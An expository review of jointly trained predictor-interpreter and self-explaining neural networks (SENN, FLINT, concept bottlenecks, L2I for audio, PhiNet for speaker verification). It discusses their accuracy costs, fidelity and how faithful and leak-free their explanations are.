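# Self-explaining and jointly trained predictor-explainer models for audio, video, graphs, structured prediction and reinforcement learning

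## How a predictor and its interpreter are trained together

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a score for each possible label. It computes the scores through layers of numbers that mean nothing to a person, and interpretability research tries to explain this computation in a way people can follow. One branch of that research builds the explanation into the network from the start. A *self-explaining model* computes its explanation while making its prediction. A related design uses two models, a *predictor* that produces the output and an *interpreter* that produces the explanation, often from the predictor's intermediate values (its *hidden layers*). Under *joint training*, one procedure fits both models at the same time, so the explanation objective also affects what the predictor learns. Researchers developed these designs mostly for image classification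 and later applied them to audio, video, graphs, structured outputs and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards.

*Post-hoc explanation* is the more common practice. It starts from a model that is already trained and leaves it unchanged. LIME, one of the best-known methods, queries the model on many altered copies of a single input and fits a simple linear model to the answers. Nothing about this can harm the model's accuracy, and for a finished model it may be the only option. But the explanation can move while the model's answer stays put. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The predicted probability shifted by no more than 0.0001, yet the explanations from post-hoc methods changed considerably. (The free-text account that a chatbot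 gives of its own answer is a different thing again, since it is further output from the same model and no part of the design ties it to the computation behind the answer.)

Explanations also differ in their *unit of interpretation*, meaning what they are made of. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this unit to sort the field into five families: weights on input features, transparent functions, concepts, prototypes and logical rules. A concept is a property, such as "has a curved beak", that the network scores for each input. A prototype is a stored or learned example that the network compares with a new input to make its decision. For example, the network might classify a handwritten digit as a 7 because it is close to a learned 7. Concepts and prototypes can overlap, because the distance from an input to a prototype can serve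 as a concept score.

### Self-explaining neural networks

The design that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, the self-explaining neural network or SENN, starts from linear regression. A linear model is easy to read for three reasons: its features are things somebody measured, each coefficient gives the direction and size of one feature's effect, and the effects simply add up. SENN keeps the sum and makes its parts more flexible:

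f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here one network computes a small number of concept scores, h₁ to hₖ, from the input x, and another network computes the coefficients, θ₁ to θₖ, from the same input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

Without a constraint on its coefficients, SENN would be no easier to understand than any other deep network, because the coefficients could change wildly from one input to the next. SENN therefore adds a stability penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures the difference between how the output responds to small changes in the input and how it would respond if the coefficients were fixed. A model with a low penalty behaves like a linear model near each input, though it may be a different linear model elsewhere.

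SENN learns its concepts without predefined labels. A second penalty trains a decoder network to rebuild the input from the concept scores, which keeps the scores from losing most of the information in the image, and a sparsity term encourages the model to use few concepts at a time. To show what a concept stands for, SENN displays the training examples that score highest on it. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the concepts followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. SENN misclassified one deer as a ship, and its explanation showed that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps explain the mistake, although most people would not call "blue and roughly uniform" a concept.

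On handwritten digits, an easy dataset, SENN's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the stability penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. Its explanations were also much more stable than those of the post-hoc methods in the comparison. However, the stability measure divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the *concept scores*, so it does not limit how far the concept scores themselves may jump when the input barely changes. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploits this gap. Its experiments altered inputs in ways that left the output of such models unchanged but significantly changed the explanation, through the stage that computes the concepts.

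### FLINT: attributes and losses

In SENN, one model must be both accurate and interpretable. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduces FLINT, which instead uses an ordinary deep network as the predictor and trains an interpreter alongside it.

An input first passes through the predictor. The interpreter takes the values from one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers and feeds them to a small network of about three layers, which outputs a few dozen non-negative numbers (36 in the CIFAR10 experiments). Parekh and colleagues call the functions that produce these numbers *attribute functions*, and each is meant to respond to one recognisable pattern. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class, and a final normalisation turns the sums into class probabilities. The interpreter is therefore also a classifier,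 and a person can check its last step by hand.

Four losses train the whole system, with adjustable weights on the last three.

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. It applies to the predictor.

The output-fidelity loss compares the two models' predictions and is large when the interpreter gives high probability to a class to which the predictor gives low probability. Since both models are still being trained, minimizing the loss can move either model's predictions towards the other's.

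The input-fidelity loss resembles SENN's. A decoder reconstructs the image from the attributes alone, and the loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. When Parekh and colleagues removed this loss, the explanations stayed short, but for most attributes the researchers could no longer find any consistent pattern among the activating images.

The remaining loss encourages conciseness and diversity through entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. Training lowers the entropy of each image's activations so that they concentrate in a few attributes. Under FLINT's formula, three attributes with activations 4, 0 and 0 have an entropy of about 0.18, while activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 give 0.91. The maximum, for three equal values, is 1.10. Training also raises the entropy of the activations averaged over a batch of images, because otherwise the system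 could achieve conciseness by using the same one or two attributes for every image. A small additional penalty keeps the activations from growing without limit.

The attributes are computed from the predictor's hidden layers, so training on the interpreter's losses also updates those layers, which is what makes the training joint. Introducing all the losses at once often led to poor results, so FLINT trains on prediction and reconstruction for two passes through the data, adds output fidelity in the third, and adds conciseness and diversity in the fourth. The exact timing of these additions matters little as long as enough training remains. In a 25-pass run on CIFAR10, adding the output fidelity loss only at pass 24 cut agreement between the predictor and interpreter from about 93% to 86%.

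### The relevance score

To explain one prediction, FLINT ranks the attributes by *relevance score*: an attribute's activation times its weight for the predicted class, divided by the largest such product in absolute value. Suppose an image gives three attributes these activations, and the linear layer holds these weights for the predicted class:

| Attribute | Activation | Weight | Product | Relevance |
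|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

Attribute B has the largest weight but is barely active, so its relevance is only a third of A's. Attribute C counts against the class. To explain a single prediction, FLINT lists the attributes whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it lists A and B. To explain a whole class, FLINT averages each attribute's relevance over the training images that the model assigns to that class.

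Dividing by the largest product removes the scale, so an image with products of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 gets the same three relevances as the one above, even though its evidence is ten times weaker. Because the threshold applies to the signed score, an attribute that counts strongly against the predicted class never appears in the list.

To show the reader what "attribute A" is, FLINT presents the three training images that activate it most, each beside a version altered to activate it further. An optimisation procedure creates the altered version by starting from a dimmed copy of the image and changing the pixels step by step, so that the relevant pattern stands out. One CIFAR10 attribute responded to white dogs, and its altered images emphasised the area around the eyes and nose. Another was used for both cars and trucks and responded mainly to wheels.

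### What the tests found

The experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used small images and modest networks, so the absolute accuracies are only of historical interest, but the comparisons between columns still matter. *Fidelity* in the last two columns is how often the interpreter predicts the same class as the predictor. For the post-hoc column, Parekh and colleagues froze a finished predictor and trained only the interpreter.

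| Data | Accuracy: predictor trained alone | Accuracy: FLINT predictor | Accuracy: FLINT interpreter | Accuracy: SENN | Fidelity: joint training | Fidelity: post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 77.8% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
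| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

On CIFAR10, the predictor's accuracy was 0.2 points lower when it was trained with an interpreter, a difference within the variation between runs. The interpreter's accuracy was within a point of the predictor's, while SENN's was almost seven points lower. SENN ran on the network its inventors had proposed for such images and FLINT on the widely used ResNet18, so the gap may partly reflect the networks rather than the two designs. The SENN result seems fair, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported 78.56% for their own model. FLINT also trained much faster, in about 1,550 seconds against SENN's 10,200, mainly because SENN's stability penalty requires the gradient of the output at every step.

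On CIFAR10, agreement was 93.2% for FLINT, 31.5% for LIME and 65.5% for VIBI, another post-hoc method. Parekh and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair because LIME and VIBI use only the predictor's inputs and outputs. A more informative comparison is with FLINT's own post-hoc variant, which trains the interpreter on a frozen predictor. Joint training raised agreement by four points on the CIFAR10 photographs and barely changed it on digits and sketches, while on clothing agreement was higher with the frozen predictor. Agreement alone therefore gives little reason to train the predictor jointly with the interpreter.

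Parekh and colleagues also asked 20 people whether the attributes made sense. The participants saw ten attributes from the sketch data, each with example images, altered images and a written description, and rated whether the description fitted the patterns. Four of the descriptions were deliberately wrong. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions in 77.5% of answers and disagreed with the wrong ones in 83.7%, so they could generally tell good descriptions from bad ones, which most work of this kind had not checked. However, 17 of the 20 were between 24 and 31 years old, and at least 16 held a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so the survey does not show that newcomers would interpret the attributes the same way unaided. It also did not cover photographs, where the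 patterns are messier than in line drawings. Finally, agreeing that an attribute looks like a dog's ears does not show that the ears decided the prediction.

### Why agreement is not faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the prediction depended on. Fidelity, as used in the table, compares the two models' answers, but models can reach the same answer in different ways. FLINT limits this by having the predictor and interpreter share most of their layers. However, the predictor has further layers of its own after the point where the interpreter branches off, and these may use information that the interpreter does not use.

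The supplement to *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* reports that, on sketch data, an interpreter that read the predictor's ninth convolutional layer agreed with the predictor 78.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.6% with the thirteenth layer and 96.0% with the sixteenth. Close to the output, however, the hidden values already amount to a decision. When Parekh and colleagues tried the output of the last block of layers, each attribute responded to a single class and only one was active at a time. An interpreter like that would agree with the predictor almost perfectly, but its explanation would only be "this is a cat because the cat attribute is on". They chose earlier layers to avoid this. High fidelity can therefore be a sign of an empty explanation, and tuning for fidelity alone will push a designer towards one.

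In 141 sketches, about 0.7% of the test set, the predictor gave the correct class but the interpreter did not rank that class in its top three. The three apples among them looked nothing like apples, and a statistical test of how typical they were of the class confirmed that they were outliers. The predictor had evidently learned something that let it classify these drawings and that the attributes did not capture. Parekh and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could warn that a prediction is unreliable, though in these cases the predictor was right.

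They admit that complete faithfulness "cannot be guaranteed" as long as the two models differ in their last part, and they suggest using the interpreter's output as the final prediction instead. The predictor would then only supply good hidden layers during training, and the explanation would describe the model that produces the prediction. Accuracy would have fallen by half a point on CIFAR10 and nearly four points on FashionMNIST.

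I think this reply settles the objection for the last step of the computation but not for the earlier ones. When the interpreter makes the prediction, the weighted sum of attributes is the decision. SENN also has this property, but it guarantees less than it seems to. Parekh and colleagues shuffled the attribute values within each input, so that every value was assigned to the wrong attribute. FLINT's interpreter lost 74.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and 74.9 on the sketches, which left it at about chance level for ten classes. SENN lost 17.5 points on CIFAR10 and only 0.3 on the sketches. Its accuracy on the sketches therefore hardly depended on which concept had which score, even though its predictions are computed from the concepts. This is probably because SENN's coefficients come from a large network that sees the entire input, and can encode the answer by themselves. Graph networks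 that offer a selected subgraph as their explanation have failed in similar ways.

### Leakage

Even when a decision does depend on the attributes, an attribute may carry information that its name and display don't convey. This is called *leakage*. In FLINT's sketch experiments, for example, one attribute responds mainly to blotchy textures, as its example images show. When Parekh and colleagues set it to zero and had the decoder redraw the sketches, they found that it also held information about which side of the picture an animal's head was on.

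Leakage is easiest to measure when the units have names. A *concept bottleneck* model computes a layer of named concept scores and must make its prediction from those scores alone. A person can inspect the scores, correct a wrong one and watch the prediction change. The standard test set is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels such as wing colour and beak shape. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on the human annotations of 112 concepts for each image, with no access to the photographs. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept bottleneck models have reported accuracies above 70%, so much of their accuracy must come from something other than the concepts as people annotated them.

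A popular variant called the concept embedding model gives each concept an internal vector of numbers in addition to the score that the user sees. Trained on the per-image annotations, it identified 67.5% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues fitted one simple classifier to its visible scores, which identified 52.2%, and another to its internal vectors, which identified 68.6%. Some of the information behind the model's predictions therefore bypasses the scores, so a person who inspects only the scores sees only part of the basis for a decision.

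The rest enters through the scores themselves. The usual training labels give every bird of a species the same list of concepts, whether or not they are visible in the photograph, so a network can do well on "red wing" by recognising the species from its head. Saralajew and colleagues compared an ordinary network, which sees the whole image, with one that computed each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The species information that a simple classifier could recover from the scores was 72% for the ordinary network and 43% for the patch-based one. When they trained the patch-based model jointly on concepts and species, recoverable species information rose to 55% and concept accuracy dropped from 90.4% to 70.6%.

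That last result matters for joint training because training for prediction can change the units of explanation until they no longer match their labels. The usual argument for joint training relies on the opposite effect, that learning to explain improves the predictor's hidden layers. As a further check, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random region. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of the same cases.

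Saralajew and colleagues stress that the 37.5% figure is only a rough reference point. A single annotator labelled each photograph, often imperfectly, and a yes-or-no label omits gradations of evidence that an image model can legitimately use. Some leakage may even help where the list of concepts is incomplete. However, the findings on internal vectors and blurring do not depend on the 37.5% figure, and they are more serious for anyone who wants to rely on the scores. Systems like FLINT are even harder to check, because their attributes have no names or human annotations and can be compared only with the pictures the system itself generates.

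### What a new kind of data requires

The two-part loss, with one part for prediction and the other for interpretation, can also be used on data other than images. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to software. The predictor is a convolutional network that estimates whether a piece of code contains a bug from measurements such as its length and the number of other classes it depends on. The interpreter is a soft decision tree, in which each node weights the measurements to compute the probability of branching right rather than left. Training minimises both models' errors and an additional loss that pulls the tree's outputs and internal features towards the predictor's.

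Over 20 datasets, the tree agreed with the predictor 85.7% of the time on average, against 71.7% for LIME. Agreement means less here than it did for FLINT, because bugs are rare in several of the datasets. In one, only 0.72% of the code is defective, and two models that labelled nearly everything "clean" would agree about as often as the tree and predictor did (99.8%). The claim that joint training also made the predictor more accurate is more doubtful. In the results table, the jointly trained predictor has the same pair of scores, to four decimal places, on four datasets whose share of buggy code runs from 0.4% to 21%. This is almost certainly an error, and it undermines the reported average gain.

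Xu and colleagues had the advantage that their inputs were already a short list of quantities with names that programmers know, so the tree could refer to them directly. Raw sound and video have no such named quantities. Parekh and colleagues wrote that FLINT's attributes and its way of showing them suited image classification, and that audio, video and graphs would need further work. Three parts of the design have to change.

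The unit of explanation comes first because everything else depends on it. A FLINT attribute is a single number for a whole image. This is acceptable for indicating that a photograph has wheels somewhere in it, but a single number can't show when a sound occurred in a recording or which two nodes of a graph an edge connects. For an agent that acts over time, the useful unit may not be part of the current input.

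A constraint also ties the unit to the input. In FLINT, this is a decoder that reconstructs the image. When the decoder was removed and nothing replaced it, the explanations were short but made of attributes that nobody could interpret. Squared error over pixels is a sensible target for small images, but it has no obvious counterpart for a graph, where the question is which connections the prediction used. An agent's decision may depend on consequences that have not yet happened and so cannot be reconstructed from the agent's observations.

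Explanations also have to be presented differently for audio. FLINT's altered images work because a person can understand a picture with exaggerated wheels at a glance. A listener would have to decipher an altered spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time, so FLINT's successor for audio builds its explanations from sound components that people can play back.

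## Audio classifiers that explain with playable sound components

FLINT's three inventors and two colleagues adapted its design to sound in a system called *Listen to Interpret*, or L2I (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022). They give the example of a monitoring system that reports an alarm in a house where a dog may also be barking and a baby crying. A resident would want to check that the alarm caused the report. An explanation method designed for images would highlight the parts of the recording's spectrogram that mattered most, but few people can read a spectrogram, and sounds that overlap in time and frequency occupy the same part of it.

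Playing the highlighted part on its own doesn't solve the problem. Parekh and colleagues tried this with an existing highlighting method on a rooster's crow buried in white noise. The map was brightest at the right frequencies, but the resulting sound was still very noisy. Such maps come from coarse hidden layers and have to be stretched to the size of the input, which blurs them. The classifier also worked on a *mel spectrogram*, a compressed spectrogram that merges the frequencies into 128 bands and loses detail needed for clean playback. FLINT's altered inputs also generally kept the noise and didn't sound like anything recognisable.

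### Splitting a recording into patterns

To make a spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short overlapping windows and measures how much of each frequency each window contains. L2I's windows last about 23 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 11.5 milliseconds. This produces a grid X of non-negative numbers, with a row for each frequency and a column for each window. L2I uses the logarithm of these values (after adding 1), which is closer to how people perceive loudness.

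*Non-negative matrix factorization*, or NMF, approximates this grid as the product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a *spectral pattern*, a fixed profile of how much energy a sound has at each frequency. The matching row of H gives its *activation*, or how strongly the pattern is present at each moment. Because neither grid may contain negative numbers, patterns can add together but not cancel out. This favours patterns that correspond to parts of the sound, such as the notes in a chord.

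L2I learns the patterns in W from training recordings before it trains the interpreter, and then keeps them fixed. This is its main difference from FLINT, which learns its attributes during joint training. The *dictionary* of patterns therefore determines from the start what each unit of explanation sounds like.

The dictionary has to suit the recordings. For ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes such as dog barks and car horns, Parekh and colleagues learned 100 patterns from all the training clips at once. The same procedure worked badly on SONYC-UST, a set of street recordings from noise sensors in New York, because many patterns captured background noise. They therefore learned ten noise patterns first, from clips in which annotators had marked none of the eight target classes. Then, for each class, they learned ten new patterns from 700 clips containing it, while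 holding the noise patterns fixed. The fixed patterns could account for the background, which left the new ones freer to capture target sounds such as saws, sirens and dogs. The final dictionary contains the 80 class patterns, some of which still sound like noise.

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, added OpenMIC-2018, a collection of 20,000 music clips covering 20 instruments, and learned 15 patterns per instrument, 300 in total. They chose the dictionary sizes based partly on earlier work that classified acoustic scenes with 128 patterns, and partly on the variety of sounds in each dataset. They also checked when adding patterns stopped reducing the losses by much. On OpenMIC, the interpreter agreed well with the classifier even with a small dictionary, so agreement gave little guidance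 on size. None of these criteria measures whether a person can recognise a pattern, and a larger dictionary divides sounds into finer pieces that may be harder to identify.

### From hidden layers to sound

The classifier is a convolutional network with six blocks of layers, and the interpreter takes the outputs of the last three as input. A small network reduces their frequency axis and stretches their time axis to produce H, a matrix of non-negative numbers with one row per pattern and one column per moment. A reconstruction loss gives H its meaning by multiplying it by the fixed dictionary and penalising the squared difference between the result and the real spectrogram.

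The interpreter then reduces each pattern's row of activations to a single number by *attention pooling*, a weighted sum over time. As in FLINT, a linear layer turns these numbers into class probabilities. L2I ranks the patterns by FLINT's relevance score, with the pooled activation in place of the attribute's activation, and keeps those that score above a threshold.

To make the selected patterns audible, L2I uses *soft masking*, which divides the energy of the real recording among the patterns. Consider one cell of the spectrogram, for one frequency at one moment, with a value of 8. The first pattern has an entry of 1.5 at that frequency and an activation of 2 at that moment, so its estimate for the cell is 3. The second pattern's estimate is 1. The first pattern therefore receives three quarters of the cell:

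8 × 3 / (3 + 1) = 6

The second receives the remaining 2. L2I does this for every cell, adds up the shares of the selected patterns and converts the resulting spectrogram back to sound. This kind of spectrogram doesn't record where each wave is in its cycle (its *phase*), so L2I copies the phase from the original recording.

The shares add up to the original value, so masking only redistributes energy already in the recording. But it can't always separate two sounds. If traffic noise and a siren fall in the same cell, the siren's pattern also receives part of the noise.

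In one demonstration, Parekh and colleagues mixed a dog's bark with a baby's cry. The classifier chose "dog", and the explanation contained almost only the bark. In another, the classifier mistook a crying baby for a car horn, and the explanation sounded like a car horn. On the street recordings, the explanations isolated dogs, music and alert signals well but were less consistent for engines and powered saws, which resemble the background.

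### Training with the classifier fixed or trainable

The 2022 version is post-hoc. Its training loss is

L = fidelity + α × reconstruction + β × sparsity

The fidelity term is the same as FLINT's, and the sparsity term is the sum of the activations, which training keeps small. The 2023 version trains both models jointly and so adds FLINT's prediction loss on the classifier's output:

L = prediction + γ × fidelity + α × reconstruction + β × sparsity

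The two versions compare as follows, with the loss weights that Parekh and colleagues used on ESC-50:

| | Post-hoc version (2022) | Joint version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | none | 1 |
| Fidelity loss | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction loss | 10 | 3 |
| Sparsity loss | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| What training changes | interpreter | interpreter and classifier |
| What makes the final prediction | classifier | interpreter |

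In the joint version, the interpreter makes the final prediction, as the FLINT paper had suggested. The classifier's last layers learn from the correct labels, and the interpreter learns the labels indirectly by matching the classifier's output.

### The cost in accuracy

The three datasets use different measures, and higher is better for all of them. ESC-50 uses plain accuracy. SONYC-UST uses the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes, which is high when a model finds the clips that contain a class without raising many false alarms. OpenMIC uses a weighted F1 score, which also combines precision and recall.

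| System | ESC-50 | SONYC-UST | OpenMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82.5% | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| L2I, joint | 70.1% | 0.581 | 0.825 |
| L2I, post-hoc interpreter | 65.4% | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| L2I, joint, no prediction loss on the classifier | 64.4% | 0.563 | 0.746 |
| FLINT interpreter | 75.3% | 0.556 | 0.827 |
| APNet | 63.6% | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| Linear model on NMF activations | 39.4% | 0.373 | 0.659 |

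The joint model performs about as well as the plain network on the street recordings and the music, but scores 12.4 points lower on ESC-50. Parekh and colleagues describe its performance as generally comparable, which doesn't fit the ESC-50 result. The plain network slightly exceeds average human accuracy on that dataset (81.3%), and the joint model falls well below it. FLINT's interpreter, which has no playable patterns, scored about five points higher than L2I, so requiring playable units may account for part of the loss. The size of that part is uncertain because FLINT's results varied by 3.6 points.

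Comparing the joint model with the post-hoc interpreter is the most direct test of joint training. Joint training gained 4.7 points on ESC-50 and 0.014 on SONYC-UST, and made no difference on OpenMIC. The gain on ESC-50 was the largest, but it may come from training more of the classifier on that dataset rather than from learning to explain. Before training the post-hoc interpreter, Parekh and colleagues adapted all of the classifier's layers to SONYC-UST and OpenMIC, but only its last layers to ESC-50. The post-hoc interpreter for ESC-50 therefore used hidden layers that had never been trained on that dataset, whereas joint training updated them.

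The evidence for the prediction loss is clearer. When Parekh and colleagues stopped applying it to the classifier's output and trained the interpreter directly on the labels, performance fell on all three datasets, by 0.079 on OpenMIC. An interpretable model of this kind seems to learn better when trained alongside an ordinary classifier, even though the classifier's final layers aren't used for the prediction.

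*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification* (Zinemanas, Rocamora and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main existing alternative, APNet, an audio prototype network that classifies a sound by its similarity to learned examples. L2I outperformed APNet on every dataset, but this is weak evidence that patterns are better units than prototypes. Parekh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to L2I's larger network. Zinemanas and colleagues had also tested APNet on tasks with one label per clip, whereas a clip from SONYC-UST or OpenMIC can have several. A recording of a violin and a drum would have to be close to the prototypes of both instruments.

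### Removing the selected sound

Parekh and colleagues evaluated the explanations only for the post-hoc version. On ESC-50, its interpreter predicted the same class as the classifier for 65.7% of clips. For the other third, L2I explains the classifier's prediction using the weights of an interpreter that predicted a different class. Replacing attention pooling with each pattern's maximum over time raised agreement to 73.3%, close to FLINT's 73.5%. On the other two datasets, attention pooling agreed with the classifier more often than either alternative.

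A *removal test* checks whether the classifier depended on the sound in the explanation. L2I subtracts the selected patterns' contributions from the spectrogram, converts what remains to sound and runs the classifier on it. The score is the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class. Parekh and colleagues report the median drop over the test clips because subtraction can create artefacts that affect the classifier unpredictably.

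Removing every pattern with a relevance above 0.1 lowered the probability by a median of 0.113. The median drop fell to 0.040 at a threshold of 0.3 and to 0.002 at 0.9, where only the highest-ranked patterns were removed. Removing an equal number of patterns at random from the less relevant ones lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. The selected sounds therefore mattered more than the others, but the classifier usually remained fairly confident without them. The random comparison is also a weak test, because it matches the number of patterns but not the amount of sound, and a pattern with low relevance may be nearly silent in the clip.

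Removing a sound shows whether it was needed, but not whether it is enough by itself. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) tested the latter in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* by giving the classifier only the explanation. They used ESC-50 clips with added background noise, a different classifier and their own adaptation of post-hoc L2I. The classifier gave the explanation the same class as the full clip in 15% of cases at a relevance threshold of 0.2, and in 2% at 0.8. L2I's threshold may contribute to the second result, because the relevance score is signed. If the pattern with the largest product counts against the class, no pattern may reach 0.8, and the explanation is then silent.

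Paissan and colleagues' own post-hoc method, L-MAC, reached 42%. It trains a decoder to select parts of the spectrogram so that the classifier's confidence stays high on those parts and drops on the rest. This training objective is very close to what the test measures, so L-MAC had an advantage. Even so, L2I's 15% is low for explanations that are supposed to contain the decisive sound.

### The listening test

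Parekh and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare post-hoc L2I with SLIME, a version of LIME for audio. SLIME divides a clip into chunks, switches them on and off to see which affect the prediction, and plays the most important ones. Each participant heard ten street recordings and saw the class the classifier had predicted for each. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each method's explanation corresponded to the part of the recording associated with that class.

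Participants preferred L2I for music and dogs and, with weaker statistical support, for alert signals. They preferred SLIME for machinery impacts and had no clear preference for the remaining classes. Overlapping sounds put SLIME at a disadvantage because in this test it could only select half-second chunks, each containing everything audible at that moment.

The test used only clips in which the predicted class was present and audible, so it measured how well each method extracts a known sound, not whether the explanation helps a listener detect a wrong prediction.

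*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard in an automated benchmark, which compares the moments that post-hoc explanations select with human annotations of when each event occurs. After tuning, some explanations were close to perfect by this measure. But a classifier can recognise a class from something else in the recording, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the annotations. Bolaños and colleagues treat the annotations only as a proxy and also show how explanations can expose such spurious correlations.

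### Does letting the interpreter decide guarantee faithfulness?

For the joint version, Parekh and colleagues argue that "faithfulness is ensured by-design" because the interpreter makes the prediction. They consider the removal test much less important here and evaluate this version mainly by accuracy. As with FLINT, the design ensures faithfulness only for the last step of the computation, and the sounds a listener hears don't fully determine the activations.

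In the masking example, the two patterns' estimates were 3 and 1, so the first pattern received 6 of the cell's 8 units. If both activations doubled, the estimates would be 6 and 2, and the first pattern would still receive 6 units. The explanation would sound the same because soft masking depends only on the ratio between the estimates. But the pooled activations could be twice as large, which could change the class probabilities. The reconstruction loss discourages activations that don't fit the recording, but it doesn't rule them out because it's only one term in the total loss.

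The activations also come from hidden layers that have processed the whole clip, so an activation for a siren pattern could rise because the network detected traffic elsewhere in the recording. The listener would still hear only the siren. This would be leakage, as in the bird classifier whose "red wing" score could depend on the bird's head.

There is some evidence that this happens. The linear model in the last row of the results table also classifies clips from the activations of NMF patterns, but it gets them by fitting the patterns to the sound, without a neural network. It reached 39.4% on ESC-50, against 70.1% for joint L2I. A version that adjusted its dictionary to the classification task reached 46.7%. Parekh and colleagues rightly present the difference as an advantage of deep networks, but it also suggests that L2I's activations carry information about the class beyond how much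 of each pattern is present. The comparison isn't exact, since the linear models averaged activations over time and used different dictionary sizes.

A removal test on the joint model would help settle this. If deleting a pattern's activation from the final sum changed the prediction much more than deleting its sound from the recording did, the activation would have to contain information from elsewhere. Parekh and colleagues don't report such a test, but a later model with a different unit of explanation has been tested this way.

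### Phonemes as evidence of who is speaking

*PhiNet* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a speaker-verification model, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It takes its unit, the *phoneme*, from forensic practice, where experts compare how two speakers pronounce particular sounds. A phoneme is a basic speech sound, such as the "n" in "no". PhiNet uses 39 English phonemes and one category for non-verbal sound.

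A separate, pretrained recogniser marks where each phoneme begins and ends. PhiNet computes features for every short frame of speech with layers from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network, and averages them over each phoneme's segments. This average is the phoneme's *trait* for that recording. For each phoneme, PhiNet measures how similar the two recordings' traits are and converts the similarity to a signed score, where positive means evidence for "same speaker". The final result is a weighted average of these scores over the phonemes that both recordings contain, mapped to the range from −1 to 1.

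PhiNet learns the weights together with the rest of the network and uses the same weights for every pair of recordings. One loss trains the network to match each recording in a batch with the other recording by the same speaker. Another makes the traits for a phoneme more similar within a speaker and less similar between speakers.

In one same-speaker pair, "n" had a score of 5.44 and the maximum weight of 1, while "h" had a score of −2.22 but almost no weight. The final result was 0.997. A user can see that the evidence from "h" was against a match and can listen to both segments. Across the whole model, "n", "s" and "m" have the largest weights and "b", "p" and "h" some of the smallest. This partly matches the view of forensic researchers that nasal sounds such as "n" and "m" are especially distinctive.

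The weights also helped to explain why a model trained on five-second clips had an error rate of 19.2% on two-second tests, against 11.0% for one trained on two-second clips. The model trained on longer clips had concentrated its weight on a few phonemes. Ma and colleagues infer that it does badly on short recordings because they often lack those phonemes.

PhiNet's interpretability considerably reduces its accuracy. The table gives equal error rates, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. All the models listed were trained on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of speech from online videos.

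| Test set | PhiNet | ECAPA-TDNN, similar training | ECAPA-TDNN, released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1, standard pairs | 4.19% | 2.65% | 1.22% |
| VoxCeleb1, hard pairs | 8.84% | 5.47% | 2.57% |
| SITW (open-source media) | 4.92% | 3.32% | 2.35% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 3.13% | 1.69% | 0.70% |

PhiNet's error rates are about 1.5 to 1.9 times those of the similarly trained network, although Ma and colleagues call PhiNet's performance comparable to that of ordinary models. The released version of the comparison network, which was trained with a better procedure, has even lower error rates. PhiNet's higher error rates are a serious disadvantage for forensic evidence, one of the uses Ma and colleagues have in mind.

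Their removal test deletes a phoneme in two ways, either by cutting its segments from the spectrogram or by dropping its trait from the final average. If a trait contained information only from its own phoneme, the two deletions should change the error rate by similar amounts. Highly weighted phonemes mattered more in both cases, but the two effects clearly differed in size. Ma and colleagues think this is because the convolutional layers combine neighbouring frames, so a trait labelled "n" also contains information about the sounds around it.

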